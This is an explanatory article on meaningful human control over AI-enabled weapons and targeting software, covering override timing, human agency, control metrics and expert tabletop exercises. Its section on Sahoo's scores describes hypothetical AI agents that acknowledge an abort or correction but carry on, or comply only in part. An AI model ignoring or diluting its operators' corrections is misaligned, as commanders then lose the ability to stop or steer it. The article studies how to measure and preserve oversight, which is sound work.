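# Meaningful human control over AI-enabled military decisions: assessing override and human agency in exercises

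## Meaningful human control, override and human agency

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have the information, time, authority and means to shape what a military system does, and can answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but it also applies to software that only recommends targets, because a person who approves every recommendation without reading it has little influence on the outcome. Armed forces commonly promise that people will stay in control of such systems, and exercises are one way to test whether they do under pressure. Control is hardest to test when the system gains more autonomy partway through a task.

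Suppose an operator supervises a set of interceptor drones that protect an airfield. For the first hour, the system proposes each target and launches only if she agrees. Then the number of incoming drones triples, and her commander changes a setting so that the system launches eight seconds after it picks a target unless she presses stop. A few minutes later, it picks an aircraft that she thinks may be friendly. The stop button still works, but she is looking at another part of the screen and doesn't see the marker until four of the eight seconds have passed. She may not have enough time left to stop the launch.

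Pressing stop would be an override: a human action that stops, changes or refuses what a machine is doing or recommending. Override capability is the ability to make that action take effect in time under the conditions of use. The commander's change of setting is an autonomy shift, which is a change during a task in what the machine may do without human approval. Here the shift removed much of the override capability, even though the stop button itself did not change.

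### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a UK-based non-governmental organisation, popularised the term "meaningful human control". From 2013 it published a series of papers arguing that international law should require such control over individual attacks (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*). Also in 2013, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects, agreed to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons. In 2016 they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts on the subject.

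The argument for the phrase "meaningful human control" had two premises. The first was that letting a machine apply force with no human control at all is ethically and legally troubling, and the second was that some kinds of human involvement fall short of control. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote in 2016 that a person "simply pressing a 'fire' button in response to indications from a computer", with no real awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise makes testing necessary, because a person's presence does not by itself prove that they have control.

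Many states accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more readily than calls for a ban. It left room for some autonomy in weapons, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid the long-running dispute over what "autonomy" means. But states could accept the requirement because it left the difficult parts undefined, so it gave engineers and exercise directors very little to look for. Abbink and colleagues still treat its precise meaning as an open question.

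### Definitions

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control in 2018, which sets two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants to strike a building because it holds a rocket launcher and no civilians, a system under her control would call off the strike if civilians walked in. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

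Neither condition requires an override button. A weapon could meet both with nobody watching it, provided that people had set sound limits in advance on its targets, area and duration (prior control). An operator with a working button could still fail the tracing condition if she did not understand the system she was supervising. The account is hard to use in an exercise because nobody can observe a "reason" directly. Staff have to build test cases in which they introduce a fact that should matter to the commander and see whether the people and machines, taken together, behave differently.

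Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, who work on human factors (the study of how people and equipment function together) for the UK's defence laboratory, gave a more practical definition in 2019. They held that people have control when they can make informed choices in sufficient time to influence the system and so produce an effect they want or prevent one they do not. An observer can check both whether a choice was informed and whether there was enough time for it to influence the system. In the airfield example, the operator probably has too little time, and possibly too little information as well if the screen shows a marker without the evidence behind it. The definition does not cover who is accountable for the result.

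US policy uses the term "human judgment" rather than "control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the current version of a policy first issued in 2012. According to the official summary from what is now the Department of War, weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that no single level suits every weapon or situation. People can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers everything from guided missiles to drone swarms, but it makes the standard nearly impossible to fail. An exercise can show a breach only if someone has defined the appropriate level beforehand.

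The difference in vocabulary is deliberate. At the UN talks in March 2026, the US delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations rejected as too weak. Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulations, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, so participants in a multinational exercise may need to agree on a standard before it starts.

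A newer American term, "controllability", is closer to override. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The definition sets no time limit, so it arguably includes corrections made too late to prevent a strike. The memorandum also bars companies from holding any power to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, which reserves the override for the chain of command.

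Between them, these definitions cover information, time and responsibility, but authority is less prominent. It deserves a separate check because an operator can see an error and have time to act, but still lack permission to stop the machine.

### Approval, veto and full autonomy

In approval mode, which military writers call "human in the loop", the machine acts only after a person agrees. In veto mode, or "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it. Under full autonomy, a weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human action, so any control people have must come from decisions they made earlier.

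Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons similarly, by the operator's role in choosing targets, regardless of how advanced the technology is. Its categories match the modes only loosely. For example, a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked its target, even though that person may be unable to call it back after launch.

For an exercise, the important difference between approval mode and veto mode is what happens when the operator does not respond. If she is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, the attack does not happen in approval mode but goes ahead in veto mode. Neither default is always safer. A missed approval can allow an incoming missile to reach a ship, which is the usual argument for veto mode in air defence. But an operator can refuse an attack in approval mode by doing nothing, while in veto mode she has to notice the problem, form a judgement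 and act before the point of no return, the moment after which no human action can prevent the effect.

Approval mode does not guarantee meaningful human control either, because agreeing can become a habit when requests arrive quickly. The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She doubted that a person supervising several AI-enabled systems at once could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before harm occurred.

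Policy often determines the mode, even when the hardware is capable of more. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that some US weapons can run fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous by policy alone. Shifting the autonomy of these weapons requires an order and perhaps a software setting. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets to anticipate a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing the present. Still, an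 exercise that tests only approval mode would test an arrangement that US planners expect to move away from.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, and does not have to use AI to do so. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes all the decisions about targets and force.

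A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Examples include Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has reportedly used to help identify people and sites to attack in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing these systems with weapons that decide and attack without human intervention. The distinction matters legally because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons and the UN talks are about weapons that engage targets, so software that proposes a thousand targets a day can fall outside both.

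Some analysts think weapons policy covers too little. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring targeting software under weapons policy. The argument is that when people approve recommendations at the machine's pace, the effect is little different from letting the machine choose. But the category would be much wider, and might include ordinary planning tools and obscure the responsibility of the officer who signs off. At the hearing where Mysyshyn spoke, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa suggested worrying less about how autonomous a system is and asking instead whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

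For someone running an exercise, the form an override takes matters more than the legal label. With decision support, an override means rejecting or altering the machine's advice. People show automation bias when they follow wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and algorithm aversion when they reject correct advice. Evaluators can therefore learn very little from a count of rejections until they establish which recommendations should have been rejected.

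### Human agency

Ingvild Bode, of the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, considers human agency an under-recognised part of judgement and control. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, her notes for a UN meeting in Geneva, Bode (2026) defines agency as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". She argues that people use AI systems and that the systems also affect how people think and what they do. She calls human control "nominal" when people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform them.

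Agency is preserved in an exercise if people still form their own judgement, set aims and affect outcomes while they work with the machine. It can be lost even when they keep a veto. For example, an intelligence officer may receive a ranked list of forty targets every morning and be able to remove any of them. Nobody attacks a target she removes. But the software chose the forty from several thousand candidates, ranked them and selected the evidence she sees, and she has no other source of information about the battlefield. On most days she removes one or two entries that look odd, and in practice the ranking, rather than her own judgement, determines the aims of the operation.

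Conversely, a commander can exercise a good deal of agency over a weapon she cannot recall after launch, if she has studied it, confined it to a small area for twenty minutes and thought through her purpose in launching it.

Human agency matters for a veto even if the machine is usually right, because a veto is useful only when the machine is wrong. To use one, a person needs grounds for disagreeing that don't come from the machine's recommendation. An officer who has lost her independent picture of the situation will override the machine at the wrong times or, more likely, hardly ever. Abbink and colleagues caution against overrating human control, since more independent systems can be faster, more accurate and free of some human failings. This is a good reason to rely less on human agency where the aim is settled and errors are easy to recognise afterwards, but a weaker one where a person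 is expected to veto the machine's mistakes.

Bode therefore recommends letting users cross-check a system's output against other data and intelligence, and giving them a way to raise challenges with the people who built or approved the system. Her second recommendation is consistent documentation, so that concerns and known risks are passed along the chain of command. She adds that the first practice depends on an organisation that is open to complaints, and a busy headquarters may not be.

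### Policy in late 2026

Neither the UN talks nor US policy had settled what human control requires by the start of December 2026. The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says the report contains elements that could serve as the basis for treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise two-year mandate to develop an instrument whose legal status remains open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In Washington, President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The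 deadline fell in early September, and Military Times was still citing the 2023 text as the rule in the middle of that month. The Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless it incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not spell out what that judgment would look like. Congress had not passed a final version by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Pentagon is pressing ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, for which an internal memo has set near-term deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

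### Kinds of exercise

Armed forces can test human control in exercises of three main kinds:

- In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario, usually with a facilitator and without a working system.
- In a simulation, they operate real or mock-up software against simulated events, at a pace that the staff control.
- In a live exercise, they use real equipment in the field, where radio delays, noise and tiredness also affect what they manage to do.

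Any of these can include planted events, such as a wrong target recommendation, that the staff insert to see how participants respond.

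## What must hold for an override to work

A planted event tests human control only if the exercise staff know what a working override requires. If they insert a wrong target recommendation and nobody stops it, the operator may not have seen it, may have believed it, may have lacked permission to refuse it, or may have pressed stop too late. The simulated missile hits the wrong target in every case, but each cause needs a different fix, so observers have to record where the override failed.

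### The override chain

For an override to work, a person must notice a problem, understand it, have the authority to intervene, decide to do so, and give a command that the system obeys while the action can still be stopped.

| Step | What an observer can record | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | When the person first looks at, mentions or selects the problem | The warning appears on a screen she isn't watching |
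| Understand | Whether she can say what is wrong and what will happen if she does nothing | She thinks the system is still waiting for her approval |
| Decide | When she makes up her mind, and whether she needs anyone's permission | She sees the error but has to call a superior |
| Act | When she gives the command, and whether it is the right one | She cancels the wrong launch |
| System obeys | When the machine's behaviour changes, and by how much | The radio link drops the stop command |

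Only some of these failures occur because something prevented the operator from overriding the system. If the operator had the evidence, the time and the permission but trusted the machine, the problem is automation bias, and giving her more time may not help.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, divides the early steps more finely into whether a cue was available, whether the person detected it, and whether they interpreted it correctly. Separating availability from detection keeps an exercise fair to the operator, who cannot notice a cue that never reached her screen. The paper also treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to justify stepping in. An operator who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so staff need to include correct recommendations too.

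An effective override requires several kinds of understanding. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list understanding the situation, understanding the system's state and predicting its behaviour as separate dimensions of control. An operator can correctly identify an aircraft as friendly and still be wrong about which mode the system is in, a mistake that is more likely just after an autonomy shift. The evidence must also arrive early enough to act on. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that a person who receives evidence only after an irreversible action cannot prevent the harm.

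Authority is easy to miss because it isn't visible on a screen. Gaube and colleagues include it in a broader condition they call oversight capability, along with skill, willingness to act and coordination among the people responsible. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between the two. The same could happen in a headquarters where both the operator and the watch officer are allowed to stop a launch. Exercise organizers can check for this by asking each of them beforehand who is supposed to stop it.

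*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an intervention as an unplanned change that is effective only within a limited time. It says a good interface also lets people prepare an intervention, correct its unwanted effects and end it. A stop button alone does little of this. An operator who wants to send an interceptor at a different drone may hesitate to press it, because stopping the launch would leave that drone free to attack.

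Engineers can test the last step without any people, so it is the easiest to demonstrate and to oversell. In simulations reported in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a control layer for robots blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval, and every such request went through once the experimenters removed the override interface. But the experimenters generated the approvals at random, so the result is good evidence that the control layer works but doesn't show whether a person would have used it well.

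### Slack

Slack is the time available minus the time required:

slack = time available − (noticing + understanding + deciding + commanding + system response)

The time available for an override runs from the machine's recommendation to the last moment when a human can still change the outcome. If the override takes longer than that, it comes too late even when everyone does their job.

In an invented example, an operator on a patrol ship supervises software that assigns interceptors to incoming drones. The software works in approval mode and has picked the wrong drone. She has 30 seconds to redirect the interceptor before the real attacker gets too close. She takes 4 seconds to notice the error, 9 to understand it, 6 to decide and 2 to give the command, and the system takes 3 to respond. The total is 24 seconds, which leaves 6 seconds of slack, so the override works.

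Now the captain switches the system to veto mode, and the interceptor launches 15 seconds after the recommendation unless someone stops it. The operator still needs 24 seconds. Her slack is minus 9 seconds, meaning that her stop command would take effect nine seconds after launch.

Workload can have the same effect without any change of mode. Suppose the system is back in approval mode with 30 seconds for each alert, and a second alert arrives 5 seconds after the first. The operator is busy with the first until second 21, since she doesn't have to wait for the system's response. The second alert needs another 24 seconds, so her answer takes effect at second 45, 10 seconds after the deadline. With these timings, she can handle a pair of alerts only if they arrive at least 15 seconds apart. For a steady stream, the gap must be at least 21 seconds, because otherwise each alert waits longer than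 the one before. An exercise that presents one alert at a time would show 6 seconds of slack but would not show that closely spaced alerts can cause her to miss deadlines.

Averages can mislead in a similar way. If the operator usually takes 4 seconds to notice a recommendation but takes 12 when she is looking at another display, her slack in those cases is minus 2 seconds. Staff should report the slow cases as well as the typical one. They should also start timing when the system produces the recommendation, not when it reaches her screen, or the calculation will leave out network delay.

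People don't really think in separate steps, so observers will often struggle to tell where understanding ended and deciding began. The total time is easier to measure than its parts, but the breakdown still helps show what to fix. A clearer warning helps an operator notice a problem sooner, but it doesn't shorten a wait for permission. If she needs 12 seconds to reach the captain, the original 6 seconds of slack become a 6-second shortfall.

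Boardman and McNeish reproduce sample system requirements from a NATO research group that show why such a calculation is useful. One says that a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, make a decision and carry it out. The bracketed text is a placeholder in the original, and each project has to put in its own number. A project can derive that number by calculating slack and check it in an exercise. Positive slack only establishes that a correct override was possible, because an operator with time to spare can still make a mistake.

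### What silence means

The captain could have switched to veto mode and kept the full 30 seconds. The operator would still have had 6 seconds of slack, but a late or missing answer would have let the action proceed instead of stopping it.

In another invented case, the software recommends 1,000 attacks, and 50 of those recommendations are wrong. The operator fails to answer 100 in time, and the errors are spread evenly, so 5 of those 100 are wrong. In approval mode, none of the 100 attacks happens, so 95 correct ones are lost. In veto mode, all 100 go ahead, including the 5 wrong ones. A ship's captain under missile attack might well accept 5 wrong attacks to keep the 95 correct ones, but an officer choosing targets in a city probably should not. If the errors were not spread evenly, veto mode would likely allow more than 5 wrong attacks, because the situations that confuse the machine tend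 to slow the operator too.

Writers on human control disagree about which default is better. Article 36's 2013 report, as quoted in Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, said that initiating an attack "should require a positive action by a human operator". Read strictly, this rules out veto mode for individual attacks, however much slack there is. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of civilian oversight work, takes nearly the opposite view. It associates real oversight with a supervisor who watches and steps in, and argues that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

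Both concerns are reasonable, but they address different failures. Article 36's rule protects against an operator being absent or overloaded, while the other argument concerns an operator who is present but has stopped thinking. Exercise staff can check for both by logging the mode at each planted event and occasionally asking the operator what will happen if she does nothing. If she answers wrongly after an autonomy shift, she doesn't know that she has to act, and her reaction times on other events are weak evidence of her ability to override the system.

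### Indicators of agency preservation

An operator can complete every step in time and still use almost no judgement of her own, so separate indicators are needed to assess whether human agency is preserved. Four such indicators are practical to use in an exercise.

The most direct test is to ask participants for their own judgement before they see the machine's advice. Staff withhold the recommendation on some events, record the participant's assessment, then show her the machine's answer and note whether she changes her mind. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, give anchoring as a reason for this order, since later judgements tend to stay close to whatever figure or option a person saw first. A participant may have good reason to change her mind, since the machine may have been right. The worrying pattern is a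 participant who abandons correct assessments for wrong advice, or who has no assessment to record. Staff can't run this test during a 15-second engagement, but they can run it during the planning beforehand.

Observers can also count the alternatives a planning team considers. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is. A team given a list of targets has to make an effort to come up with a reason to attack none of them. If the team never discusses an option that the software didn't offer, its agency is doubtful. However, participants who know that observers are counting can easily inflate the count by mentioning a couple of token alternatives, so it's better to check whether anyone looked for evidence that could have favoured another option.

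Who framed the options also matters. Boardman and McNeish's first dimension of control is the degree to which a user can choose from all the possible courses of action. The intelligence officer's ranked list of forty targets reduces that choice even when she can reject every target on it. Observers can record who set the filter, whether participants can see what it removed, and whether they can change it during the exercise. A useful test is to plant a good option that the software wrongly excludes.

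Finally, people must be able to refuse without penalty. According to Amoroso and colleagues, an operator who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. An observer can check whether refusals require a written explanation and approvals don't, how the commander reacts to the first refusal of the day, and whether the unit counts refusals as delays in its performance figures. Exercises probably understate this pressure, because a refusal in training rarely affects a career.

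These indicators can conflict with slack, because recording an independent judgement and looking for alternatives both take time. If an operator has 6 seconds to spare, a procedure that adds 10 seconds will preserve her agency but leave her too little time to override.

### How three accounts of control compare

The override chain focuses on the person at the console. Other, broader accounts of meaningful human control each include checks that the chain leaves out.

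Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed statements and papers on the subject from 2013 to 2021 and reduced them to five elements:

- Awareness covers knowledge of the weapon, of the place where it will operate, and of how the two will interact.
- Weaponeering is the choice of a weapon for the task, including the choice not to use an autonomous one.
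- Context control means limits on the weapon's settings, area and duration, and possibly a live link through which a person can intervene.
- Prediction is the ability to foresee what the weapon will do.
- Accountability means that someone can fairly answer for the result.

Kwik treats prediction and accountability as goals that people reach by getting the other elements right. The elements come in order, because a commander must understand a weapon to choose it sensibly. The central figure is the person who decides to deploy the weapon. An operator's real-time override belongs to only one part of one element, the live link that Kwik calls linked control.

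Every step in the override chain has to be present, because even an operator with an excellent understanding of the system can't stop it without a working stop command. Kwik's elements allow some substitution. For example, a commander who finds a weapon hard to understand can confine it to a smaller area for a shorter time. An exercise director who sees a blocked override should therefore ask what other limits were in force before concluding that there was no human control. Kwik synthesised what others had proposed and did not test whether commanders who satisfy the elements get better results, so the list is more useful for deciding what to examine than for judging how much of each element is enough.

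NATO's research group HFM-330 took a broader approach in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, a report published by the NATO Science and Technology Organization in December 2025. The report distinguishes types of control by whether people exercise it in real time or beforehand, alone or with others, and directly or indirectly. The group found no universal solution. Its report offers 17 methods for securing control, from technical design practices to measures of situational awareness and organisational training, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

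The report also presents a "holistic bowtie model". *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a map that connects a single human-machine system with the organisations, societies and global environment around it. The model is too broad to give an observer at a console a specific event to time. It is more helpful after a failure, when a training budget or a rule written two years earlier may explain a late override.

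In many headquarters, one person notices the problem, another decides and a third gives the command. The conversations between them take time that no single person's reaction time includes. Dividing control this way can also unintentionally produce the "nominal" control that Bode describes, since each person may have a role but too little information to object.

Amoroso and colleagues extend the requirement to decision-support systems, where a person formally decides everything. They propose that decision-makers must be able to assess whether the software's perceptions are true, form well-informed judgements about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of following them, and filter its information and advice. Unlike Kwik's deployer, who chooses a weapon and sets its limits, the people who need control here receive advice, which may distort their picture of events before they decide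 anything.

They also distinguish inherent from induced time scarcity. Scarcity is inherent when the situation imposes it, as in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. It is induced when commanders press people to keep up with the machine. Their example is the reported use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza. Both kinds have the same effect in the slack formula, but an army can remove induced scarcity by allowing more time. Anyone who finds negative slack in an exercise should therefore check whether the situation or the commanders set the deadline.

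Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that faster software necessarily gives people more time. Even a highly accurate warning system can produce a rare false alarm, so someone has to check any alarm that might lead to a nuclear response. If, hypothetically, the software detects a launch two minutes earlier than people would but verification takes three minutes, the decision-makers lose a minute. The argument depends on how long verification takes, which the paper doesn't measure. An exercise could measure it by timing the same team with and without the software.

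### Whether the machine interprets an order as meant

The last step of the chain used to be mostly mechanical: the stop command arrived or it didn't. AI agents that take instructions in ordinary language can receive a command, acknowledge it and do something else. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a score for this, the Interpretive Alignment Score:

IAS = 1 − (1/N) × Σ d(intended meaning, actual interpretation)

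N is the number of test instructions, and the sum runs over all of them. The function d measures how far the agent's interpretation of an instruction is from what the operator meant, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete divergence. An overall score of 1 means that the agent understood every instruction as intended.

To run the test, a panel of military operators writes instructions, including orders to abort, as they would really phrase them, and records precisely what each one means. A red team, which plays the adversary, then creates misleading circumstances such as false intelligence reports or spoofed sensor data. The agent receives every instruction in both normal and manipulated conditions. Evaluators infer how the agent interpreted each instruction from its actions and, where visible, its reasoning. The agency buying the system sets the minimum score.

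Averaging the scores can hide a failed override. An agent that interprets 19 instructions perfectly but treats the twentieth, "abort", as an order to carry on would score 0.95, the same as the healthy starting value in Sahoo's worked scenario. Reporting the worst result alongside the average, or scoring abort commands separately, would be safer for overrides. The score also depends heavily on the distance measure d, because somebody has to decide how far "hold fire" is from "fire only if attacked". Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics still need calibration with real data.

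A companion measure, the Correction Impact Ratio, is closer to what an exercise observer can see. It is the ratio of the change in behaviour that a correction produced to the change the operator intended. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. In the hypothetical worked scenario, a commander tells surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, which gives a ratio of 0.4.

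Sahoo combines these and four other measures into an overall score equal to the lowest of the six, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. This suits the override chain, but the scoring is lenient on the disobedient drone. The system divides the drone's ratio of 0.4 by the target of 0.6 to get 0.67, which is above the alert level of 0.6. On its own, that result would lead to extra monitoring but would not restrict what the drone may do. The restriction in the scenario comes from a different measure, the gap between what the drone and its commander believe.

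A weighted sum can give a high score to a system whose override would never work. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a score in which the ability to override counts for 0.30 and time to intervene for 0.10, with the rest going to understanding, prediction and audit. Under these weights, which are only illustrative, a system that left no time to intervene could still score 0.90. Anyone who combines ratings and observations from an exercise must also choose between adding them and taking the minimum.

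AI agents also make the point of no return harder to identify. An agent may take twenty small steps, each authorised and harmless on its own, that together commit a force to an attack. Sahoo proposes scoring each action by how hard it is to undo and requiring the agent to stop for human authorisation when the total reaches a limit. If the agent misses a scheduled check-in with its operator, it may take only reversible actions until contact resumes, so silence counts as neither full approval nor a veto. In an exercise, staff would have to track how far the agent's actions have committed the force, since there is no single launch to time.

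### Fast systems and prior control

The main objection is that a real-time override is the wrong test for fast systems. If a ship's gun has four seconds in which to hit a missile, an operator who needs 24 will fail every time, and nobody learns anything from measuring her failure. Boardman and McNeish say live supervision may also be impossible when an enemy jams the link, when there are too many machines for the available people, or when the information is too complex to process. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, goes further and argues for replacing "control" with "command", partly because constant human intervention would remove much of the practical benefit of autonomy.

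Kwik found that sources openly disagreed on only one element, linked control. Some, including the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, hold that people must take part in decisions in real time. Others, including Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, argue that a live link is not strictly required. Kwik kept linked control in the framework with a caveat and left the legal question open.

The usual reply is that control exercised beforehand can replace an override. People can limit the weapon itself and also control its surroundings, for example by closing the airspace to civilian aircraft. Devitt's 2023 chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*, considers "advance control directives", with which people would authorise actions in advance for operations that run faster than real time. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe a related safeguard in the 2012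 version of the US weapons directive, which required a weapon to stop or request further input if it could not complete an engagement as its operator intended.

Prior control is a good answer to the speed problem, but it also needs to be tested. It depends on someone foreseeing the situations that matter, which gets harder the longer a weapon operates and the more its surroundings change. Exercise staff can introduce an event that the limits were not designed for, such as a medical helicopter entering the permitted area after activation. They can then see whether the weapon stays within its limits, whether the limits protect the helicopter, and whether anyone realises that the assumptions behind the limits no longer hold.

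So the objection is right about individual shots at machine speed, and an exercise should not count an override of such a shot as a safeguard. But someone chose to let the system run that fast. In the ship example, the captain's shift to veto mode removed the operator's ability to prevent the first launch, and the captain may have had several minutes to think about it. Observers should record whether the captain knew the shift would do this and who could have objected to it. The operator's command takes effect at second 24, too late to stop the launch at second 15, but it can still prevent every later launch if it halts the whole system.

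## What practitioners and experts report in interviews, surveys and tabletop exercises

A log can record when the captain switched to veto mode and when the operator pressed stop, but exercise staff have to ask the operator whether she thought she was allowed to press it. Since 2020, several research groups have used tabletop exercises, interviews and surveys to ask experts and officers about human control over military AI. They mostly asked how much control people want or how far they would trust a system, and hardly ever asked whether a person had managed to stop one.

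### Levels of control in the UNIDIR exercises

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the largest of these projects, a series of six regional tabletop exercises between September 2020 and June 2021. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) reports that 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries took part. Governments nominated some of them, and UNIDIR invited the others.

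The organisers divided an attack into five steps: finding the target, tracking it, making final checks, engaging it and assessing the result. For each step, participants chose between full direct control by the operator, approval mode, veto mode and full autonomy. They did this first in general terms and then again for each of four scenarios. All four scenarios were set on land in a war between two states, but they differed in the kind of target, whether its location was known and the risk to civilians.

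Participants' choices varied with both the step and the risk to civilians. They were most willing to accept autonomy in finding and tracking targets. Technical and military experts leaned towards veto mode or full autonomy for these steps, while legal experts preferred approval mode where civilians were at greater risk. For the final checks in the riskier scenarios, legal experts tended to want full direct control, while the other two groups were also open to approval mode. Participants made their strictest choices about engagement in most scenarios. However, when the target's location was known and civilians faced little or no risk, opinions on engagement were spread almost evenly across all four levels.

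The group never reached a consensus, although few participants chose either extreme across all the steps. Their choice for one step also depended on how much autonomy the system had in the steps before and after it. This makes changing the level of autonomy more complicated, because a commander who hands tracking over to the system may also need to tighten control over the launch.

Legal experts were open to both approval and veto mode, but they assumed that the operator and the weapon could stay in contact. Some military experts valued a weapon that could carry on without a link, while others worried that the operator would no longer know what it was doing or be able to intervene. An exercise can test the legal experts' assumption by cutting the link.

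The three expert groups' answers are hard to compare because, when the organisers asked for the "most suitable" level of control, technical experts judged what was feasible, military experts what was useful and legal experts what was lawful. A lawyer who chose approval mode and an officer who chose veto mode might not have disagreed, since a veto can be useful and unlawful in the same situation. Persi Paoli and colleagues say the scores were meant to start discussions, not to provide statistics.

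The exercises also left out decision-support systems used for planning. After a pilot, the organisers dropped the earlier stages of targeting to leave more time to discuss the attack. So the results don't show how much control experts would want an intelligence officer to have when given a ranked list of forty targets every morning.

### Combinations of unpredictable conditions

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) used more detailed scenarios at a meeting on 22 and 23 January 2024 with 25 military lawyers and government policy advisers, plus a few other experts. The scenarios involved two imaginary loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive at a target when they recognise one. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes the discussion.

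Alpha-100 could search 20 square kilometres for up to two hours and attack tanks. In tests, it recognised targets with 85% accuracy in clear conditions and 65% in cluttered surroundings. Beta-100 could search for people for up to 20 minutes. Both were mainly intended for places where communication was impossible, so nobody could call them off after launch.

Participants first rated each weapon permissible, permissible with limits or off-limits, or said they needed to know more. The form included a question about whether their reasons were legal, ethical, operational or policy-related. They then considered a specific mission and listed the control measures it required, such as a shorter search time, a smaller area or the ability to intervene.

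| Imaginary use | How participants responded |
|---|---|
| Attack tanks in an area free of civilians | Most tolerated it |
| Attack tanks using machine learning, which raises accuracy from 85% to 95% | About half rejected the use of machine learning outright |
| Attack pick-up trucks with mounted gun turrets where civilians may be present | All wanted much stricter limits, and more than half rejected attacks on such targets altogether |
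| Attack soldiers in trenches | They split evenly |
| Attack civilians whom software judges to be taking part in the fighting | All found it unacceptable |

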